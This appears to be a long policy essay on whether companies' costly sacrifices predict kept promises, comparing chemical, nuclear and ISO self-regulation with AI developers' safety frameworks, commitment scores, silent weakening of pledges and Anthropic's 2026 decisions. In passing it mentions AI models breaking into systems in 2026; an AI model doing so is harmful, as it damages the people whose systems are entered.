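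All these certificates depend on auditors whom the companies choose and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truthtelling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what that does to the results in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far fewer plants as falsely compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution. (Those audits were compulsory, but an auditor who hopes for repeat business has the same temptation in a voluntary scheme.)

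### The Tylenol recall

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had filled with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson, which made the painkiller, stopped advertising it, warned the public and recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, with a retail value of more than $100 million. Business schools have taught the case ever since as an example of a company putting safety before profit.

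Johnson & Johnson's Tylenol recall was large, public and irreversible. The company could have argued that it was not at fault, because the poisoner had apparently tampered with the bottles after they left the factory. But the recalled bottles' retail value of $100 million overstates what the company gave up. Shops in Chicago had already taken Tylenol off their shelves, and few Americans would have bought the remaining capsules. If three-quarters of the recalled bottles had become unsaleable anyway, the recall cost about $25 million in retail sales, plus the expense of collecting and destroying the bottles.

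The company also had a valuable brand to save. Tylenol held more than a third of an American market worth about $1.2 billion a year. Its share fell to about 7% after the deaths but recovered to around 30% within a year, and regaining those 23 points was worth about $276 million in annual sales. The company's new tamper-resistant packaging and heavy promotion, including coupons, probably explain some of the recovery, but a company that cared only about profit could easily have decided that the recall was worth its price.

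That doesn't prove profit was the motive. Nobody knew in October 1982 that the brand would recover, and some marketing experts publicly predicted it wouldn't.

The company's later record is mixed. After another poisoning in 1986, it stopped selling Tylenol capsules over the counter. But in 2009 the subsidiary that makes Tylenol sent contractors into shops to buy up faulty packets of another painkiller, Motrin, without announcing a recall. In 2015 the same subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated medicines for children and agreed to pay $25 million. By then, most of the people who had managed the 1982 recall had long since left the company.

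### Which features went with better conduct

| Case | What companies paid | What outsiders could see | What happened to those that fell short | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before certification | Dues and staff time, largely at their own discretion | Membership | Pressure from other members | Pollution fell no faster than elsewhere; accidents may have fallen |
| Responsible Care, with certification | The same, plus regular audits | Membership and a certificate | They could fail the audit | No measurable further change |
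| INPO | About $1 million a reactor each year, plus repairs and training | Very little, though the regulator could see more | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible shutdown | Large improvement, with no comparison group |
| ISO 14001 | Roughly $25,000 to more than $100,000 a facility | The certificate | They could lose the certificate | Mixed, but the strongest studies found less pollution |
| Tylenol recall | Up to $100 million, partly recovered | Almost everything | Not applicable | Better packaging, then serious failings decades later |

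The table gives little support to the idea that a high entry cost is enough to separate careful companies from careless ones. INPO's dues were trivial for a utility, and every operator paid them, so they couldn't have separated the two. ISO 14001 certification cost a significant amount, but whether a company paid for it before customers insisted seems to have mattered more. None of these programmes charged a fee so high that careless companies would have refused to pay it, so the evidence neither confirms nor refutes Spence's model.

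The case for inspection is stronger. INPO's inspectors were engineers who visited the plant, and the better studies favour ISO 14001, the other scheme that had outside checks from the start. But Responsible Care's certification is a clear counterexample. Inspection is probably more effective when it examines conduct rather than paperwork, and when the inspector doesn't depend on the company for future work. The same two conditions distinguish demanding audits of AI developers from easy ones.

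Expulsion was most effective where membership was valuable. A chemical company that left Responsible Care could keep making chemicals, and antitrust law limited how the association could punish it. By contrast, a utility that left INPO would have put its insurance at risk, and the regulator requires reactor owners to be insured. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier. King took a similar view in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which says effective programmes rely on an outside threat and impartial checks.

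Under American law, if a nuclear accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, now by more than $100 million each. This shared liability gives well-run utilities a financial reason to support strict inspection of badly run ones. But it also reduces what a badly run utility would pay for its own accident, so it needs to be combined with inspections.

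Chemical companies shared a bad reputation, but they did not share such a bill. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion without reducing pollution.

INPO is a single case that combined inspections, financial penalties, shared liability and a strong regulator, so nobody can tell from it which of these mattered most or whether any would have worked alone.

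### Where the comparison with AI is weak

There are too few frontier developers for a study like King and Lenox's. Suppose six of the twelve developers with published safety frameworks joined a programme, and five of the members later behaved well but only three of the others did. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the members' favour about 27% of the time.

Peer pressure can be easier when there are few companies, as it was for INPO. However, Rees noted that government regulation limited economic competition between utilities. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, which did not usually happen to a utility that shut a reactor for repairs. The developer's competitors therefore have less reason than other utilities did to help it, and more reason to continue with their own models.

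AI also changes much faster. King and Lenox could track the same 246 chemicals for ten years, and a reactor runs for decades on largely the same design. AI developers replace their models within months. An inspector who came every two years, as INPO's do, would miss several generations of models, and a test that revealed carelessness in one generation might be useless for the next.

Most importantly, chemical plants report their pollution every year, and researchers can count deaths and hospital admissions. The worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened, so nobody can check whether developers that spend more on safety cause fewer of them. The break-ins of 2026 are few, and outsiders learned about many of them from the developers themselves. A careful developer that searches its records may report more incidents than a careless one that doesn't, just as members of Responsible Care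 may have appeared to pollute more because they reported more fully.

Chemical companies and utilities acted after disasters had turned the public against them, whereas some AI developers published safety frameworks in 2023, well before their models broke into anyone's systems. Those early promises were therefore somewhat more voluntary, although the developers already expected regulation. The developers also made them before feeling the commercial pressure that a real accident or a close race with a rival would bring.

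## Whether developers that paid kept their other promises

Chemical companies' efforts to prevent accidents were a poor predictor of whether they would cut pollution. People make a similar inference when they expect an AI developer that has given up a contract or delayed a model to also keep the promises in its safety framework.

### From one sacrifice to another promise

Paying for one safety measure is good evidence that a developer will keep a different promise only if three conditions hold. The motive for paying must also lead the developer to keep the other promise, the developer must still have that motive when the promise falls due, and the temptation to break the promise must be no larger than the cost the developer accepted for the safety measure.

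Developers adopt safety measures for different reasons. A developer that secures its model weights because it fears theft has no extra reason to study whether its models deceive people.

How much a developer would gain by breaking a promise matters, because a past sacrifice shows only the minimum it will give up for safety. Suppose that 40 of 100 developers would give up less than $200 million for safety, 30 would give up between $200 million and $2 billion, 20 between $2 billion and $20 billion, and 10 more than that. If one of them gives up $200 million, it is not among the first 40. The chance that it would give up $2 billion rises from 30% to 50%, but the chance that it would give up $20 billion rises only from 10% to about 17%, so an outsider should still expect it to break a promise that would cost $20 billion to keep.

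This makes the inference look a little worse than it is, because developers may accept a larger loss to prevent a larger harm. The same dollar loss is also a smaller sacrifice for a company that has grown. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers cost it perhaps 9% of its revenue in 2025, and the same share of its revenue in late 2026 would be about $6 billion a year.

### What the White House scores measure

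Nobody keeps a full record of which promises each developer has kept. The closest is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The study divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that the company had met each item. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

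The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies got at most two-thirds of the marks, so the average can't exceed 21%. The next lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies don't make models that produce either, and most of those got the marks automatically.

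These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company gets zero for guarding its weights well if it says nothing about it, but gets credit for describing a secure research environment whether or not the security works. The study acknowledges that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. It also gave companies credit for a helpful step even when their other conduct contradicted that step.

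OpenAI's score shows that a company can rate highly on disclosure without keeping a promise. OpenAI came first even though it had closed its Superalignment team seven months before the study's cut-off date, without giving the team the computing power it had promised. The study left out leaks and press reports so that it would judge every company on its own publications. OpenAI did not get the mark for empowering its safety teams, but that was only one of 30 items, and Anthropic didn't get it either.

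### Promises that changed

The White House scores don't measure how often developers rewrite their promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks one commitment at a time. Only seven of the twelve developers with frameworks had published more than one version. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, when they had to act or how firm the commitment was. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

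Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Where developers published an account of their revisions, they failed to identify 64% of all material changes, or 30% if mentioning the general area of a change counts as identifying it. They failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. xAI published no account of its revisions.

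Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. A later version removed the number and dates and referred only to "historical rates". When the company announced that version, it said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help code the changes and to check the coding, and no second person coded them independently. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64% is less reliable than the finding that most changes weakened commitments. The count also weights a pause pledge and a minor reporting duty equally.

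Anthropic's revision of February 2026, which dropped the pause pledge, was the largest Zhu examined. Of the 69 commitments in the previous version, Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 and strengthened four. It also added 26. It explained at length why it was loosening commitments that rivals had not matched. But it published no marked-up copy of this revision, although it had for five others, and its explanation left out some of the losses, including a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

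An earlier episode comes closer to testing whether a developer that adopts a costly safeguard also keeps its other promises. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards, which included AI systems that watched for requests about biological and other weapons. It did this as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them. But its 2023 framework had also promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third, including tests that would warn of the danger. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that those tests were still missing. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 framework and that the current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

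Anthropic kept its promise about the safeguards, which were a continuing expense, but rewrote its promise about the definition, which would have cost little more than staff time. It may have thought the safeguards made people safer and the definition was paperwork, or it may have kept the promise that more people were watching. In either case, its spending on the safeguards was a poor guide to whether it would write the definition.

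### Did the developers that paid more do better?

Five frontier developers appear in both studies. The last two columns of this table come from Zhu's counts.

| Developer | White House score | Changes to existing commitments that weakened them | All changes that its account failed to identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 94% | 57% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 88% | 62% |
| Google | 77% | 58% | 63% |
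| Microsoft | 73% | 69% | 86% |
| Meta | 67% | 46% | 67% |

Anthropic has made more visible sacrifices than the other developers, but it doesn't come first in any column. It is one item behind OpenAI on the White House score. It weakened a much larger share of its commitments than Google, Microsoft or Meta did, though it gets no credit in the last column for publishing revisions in marked-up form.

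The middle column disadvantages developers that initially promised a lot, because they had more to take back. Anthropic's framework had the highest score in Stelling and colleagues' 2025 assessment, which preceded the framework's big revision. Meta had promised less, and its 2026 revision added 57 commitments. A developer that weakens half of its strong promises may still be more tightly bound than one that has strengthened weak ones.

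The White House scores are also too early to test the effect of most of the sacrifices. The researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, before Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies, refused the Pentagon's terms or delayed its next model. Company size may explain part of the ranking. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, and most are very large companies with plenty of staff to write public documents.

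Even a perfect set of scores would prove little with five companies, because the one that had paid the most would come first by chance one time in five. Outsiders also can't be sure which company had paid the most. The two studies therefore neither support nor refute the claim that developers that pay more keep more of their promises.

### Two decisions in February 2026

Anthropic gave up its pause pledge, which had become inconvenient, in a new policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Two days later, the same managers stood by two contract terms that kept the Defense Department from using Claude for every lawful purpose, though they knew the company might lose a large part of its business as a result.

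The timing is partly a coincidence. Anthropic had already defended the two terms in autumn 2025, and it can't have written a new safety policy in a few days. But the same people made both decisions within a few months.

Anthropic's expected loss from refusing the Pentagon was probably some hundreds of millions of dollars, but a long pause could have cost it much more. If six months without a new model had reduced its revenue for the first half of 2026 by 30%, it would have lost $4.9 billion and fallen behind its rivals. Even certainty that Anthropic refused the Pentagon out of concern for safety would therefore have given only modest grounds for expecting it to keep its pledge if that required a long pause.

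One of at least three possible explanations for the two decisions is that they had separate motives. The contract terms limited what a customer could do with Claude, while the pledge limited what Anthropic could do. A company may care a great deal about government surveillance and less about slowing its own research. Separate motives explain the ban on surveillance better than the ban on autonomous weapons. Amodei objected to the weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough, which is close to the kind of judgement developers are meant to make under a safety framework.

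Anthropic's reasoning suggests that it made both decisions by judging whether acting alone would help. TechTrenches reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company's pause does not make the world safer if the others carry on. Refusing the Pentagon, by contrast, kept Claude out of surveillance whatever the others did.

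OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. If a lone pause is pointless because rivals would carry on, a lone refusal should be nearly pointless for the same reason. Anthropic could reply that if it paused, it would lose its place at the frontier and much of its influence, which would not happen if it lost a contract. It could also say that some things are wrong to take part in even if somebody else will do them, but then it would have to explain why developing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards isn't one of them.

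The third explanation is that competition is gradually weakening Anthropic's commitments. TechTrenches notes that Anthropic made the pledge when it was worth about $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion, and had dropped it by the time investors valued the company at $380 billion, though TechTrenches doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change. On this view, Anthropic kept the two contract terms because it could still afford to, and would drop them if keeping them became too expensive. Its earlier relaxation of other military restrictions fits this view, but its refusal since February to drop the last two fits less well.

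These explanations lead to different predictions about Anthropic's remaining promises.

| Explanation | Promises Anthropic should keep | Promises it should drop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate motives | Limits on governments and other customers | Limits on its own research |
| One judgement about what helps | Those that do good even if rivals ignore them | Those that work only if rivals follow |
| Weakening under competition | Those that stay cheap | Any that become expensive enough |

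Anthropic's later conduct is some evidence against separate motives. In June it said it would slow down only if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, which TechTrenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept". In November it delayed a training run by six weeks without waiting for other developers, so it will sometimes limit its own research. The delay fits the second explanation, because better security helps even if rivals carry on. It also fits the third, because the company could easily absorb a six-week delay.

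Anthropic did more in November than it had promised in June, but in February it promised less than before. It seems more willing to make sacrifices it chooses at the time than to commit to them in advance. A careful company that distrusts rigid rules might well behave this way. But its sacrifices are then much stronger evidence of what it will do when it thinks a sacrifice is worthwhile than of whether it will keep a promise it has come to regret.

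### How the stock market listing changes the incentives

Anthropic made both of its February decisions as a private company. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and investors now revise its valuation every day instead of every few months. At a market value of $1.3 trillion, a pause that lowered the share price by 5% would cost shareholders $65 billion. Those shareholders include employees who would have to recommend the pause.

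The founders' voting majority protects a costly promise only while they are willing to accept the loss themselves. They may also worry that researchers who expect part of their pay in shares could leave for a competitor whose shares are rising.

Some of the new incentives favor safety. Anthropic could use the money from the offering to survive a long delay without asking private investors for more. Employees who can sell their shares can better afford to resign and say why. A much larger group of investors can now sue over a false statement about safety. Overall, the listing probably makes Anthropic's statements about safety more accurate but its most expensive promises harder to keep.

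Outsiders should give less weight to what they learned about the company before the listing, but not ignore it. Someone who was 75% confident that Anthropic was careful, and who sees a one in five chance that the new pressures will make a careful company careless, should lower that confidence to 60%.

The six-week delay was Anthropic's first publicized sacrifice after the listing, but the shares rose on the day of the announcement. The delay therefore didn't show whether the company would stick to a safety measure while its share price was falling.

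### Whether people believe costly signals

A costly signal fails if outsiders see the cost but don't draw the right conclusion from it. Most experiments on this concern threats of war rather than promises about AI, so they are a rough guide at best.

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) tested the theory with games in which a sender threatened a receiver over a prize. The experimenter randomly chose which senders would carry out their threats. A sender could make the threat for nothing or pay 2 points. A bluffing sender always did better by not paying, so a receiver who worked through the payoffs would have known that a paid threat was real. The receiver earned 6 points for backing down, 10 for standing firm against a bluff, and 2 for standing firm against a real threat.

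Determined senders were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts. But receivers were no more likely to back down after a paid threat than after a free one. After a free threat, 51% of receivers backed down in the online version and 56% in the laboratory.

In a later survey, Quek asked 1,707 American adults about an imaginary country that threatened war over territory. Each person read about one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

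| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low costs made a threat more believable only when they were reducible. Quek suggests that a low cost of the other three kinds may itself look like a lack of resolve. High instalment costs produced no statistically significant improvement over no cost, which is unfavourable for developers because most of their safety spending is of that kind.

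The table also shows that wording strongly affected the ratings. The threats in the first column all cost nothing and differ only in which kind of cost the description mentions, yet their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, a bigger difference than a high sunk cost made. Comparisons within a row are therefore the safest. A developer could probably gain as much by describing a sacrifice well as by making a larger one.

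Politicians may read such signals better than the players in the games did. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of Israel's parliament and the public, and found that both groups took sunk costs and tied hands as signs of resolve. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of the games, because survey respondents only gave a judgement, while players risked their own earnings on theirs. A regulator might likewise say that a developer's sacrifice impressed it without relaxing any rules.

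People may also be slower to believe reassuring signals than threatening ones. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) found that Americans took even a small military mobilization by another country as evidence of hostility but doubted conciliatory gestures, including large ones. Safety sacrifices are meant to reassure people, so if the same bias applies to companies, a single break-in by an AI model could undo the effect of several expensive delays.

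Governments seem to understand that spending money purely as a signal is a poor way to persuade anyone. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, Altman and Quek (2024) reviewed the examples in the research literature and found almost no clear-cut cases of governments doing this. They argue that governments prefer to spend the money on something useful, such as improving their chances in a war or paying some of the war's costs in advance. AI developers similarly get something useful for their money when they spend it on security or monitoring.

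The experiment closest to the question about developers suggests that people can also put too much trust in promises that take effort to make. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) varied how much effort a person had to put into making a promise. Recipients trusted promises more often when making them took more effort, but the people who made those promises were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients did not think the harder promises were more reliable. This is a working paper, and it could have missed a small difference in trustworthiness, but the lack of a significant difference is what Spence's model would predict if honest and dishonest people found the effort equally easy.

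### When a sacrifice becomes an excuse

A sacrifice might even make a developer's later promises less reliable. Moral licensing is the idea in psychology that people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterwards. In an experiment by Monin and Miller (2001), people were more willing to say that a job suited a man better than a woman after they had the chance to reject sexist statements.

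The evidence for moral licensing is weaker than its fame suggests. Blanken and colleagues (2015) combined 91 studies and found a modest average effect. If you picked one person who had just done a good deed and one who hadn't, the first would behave worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the deed made no difference. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. When Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this, one method reduced the 59% to about 55% and another left no effect.

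Whether a good deed leads to better or worse behavior afterward may also depend on its cost. Gneezy and colleagues (2012) found that people who had done good at their own expense tended to keep behaving well, apparently because they came to see themselves as generous. Good deeds that cost nothing didn't have that effect, and sometimes people behaved worse after them. If companies are similar, outsiders should worry more about a developer that has just signed a vague pledge than about one that has just lost a contract over its commitments.

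Ormiston and Wong (2013) found that large American companies with a better record of social responsibility went on to behave less responsibly, particularly when their chief executives cared about appearing moral. Such companies may differ in other ways, so the study can't show that the good record caused the bad behaviour.

No study has looked for moral licensing inside a frontier developer. A manager could plausibly argue that a company that has just stood up to the Pentagon has earned the right to skip a test, but nobody has reported such an argument. Anthropic's two decisions of February 2026 are weak evidence of licensing, since it dropped the pledge before its final refusal to the Pentagon.

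Outsiders may also excuse a company's broken promise when it has just done something they admire. The refusal made headlines and helped send Claude to the top of Apple's app chart in the same week that Anthropic removed its pause pledge. The engineer who writes TechTrenches had recommended Anthropic by name as one of two companies that "got it right", and later regretted relying on a promise that the company could delete. The best protection is to check each promise against its original wording when it falls due, even when the company is getting good publicity. Obsolete did this in May 2025 and noticed the missing definition the day Anthropic announced its new safeguards.
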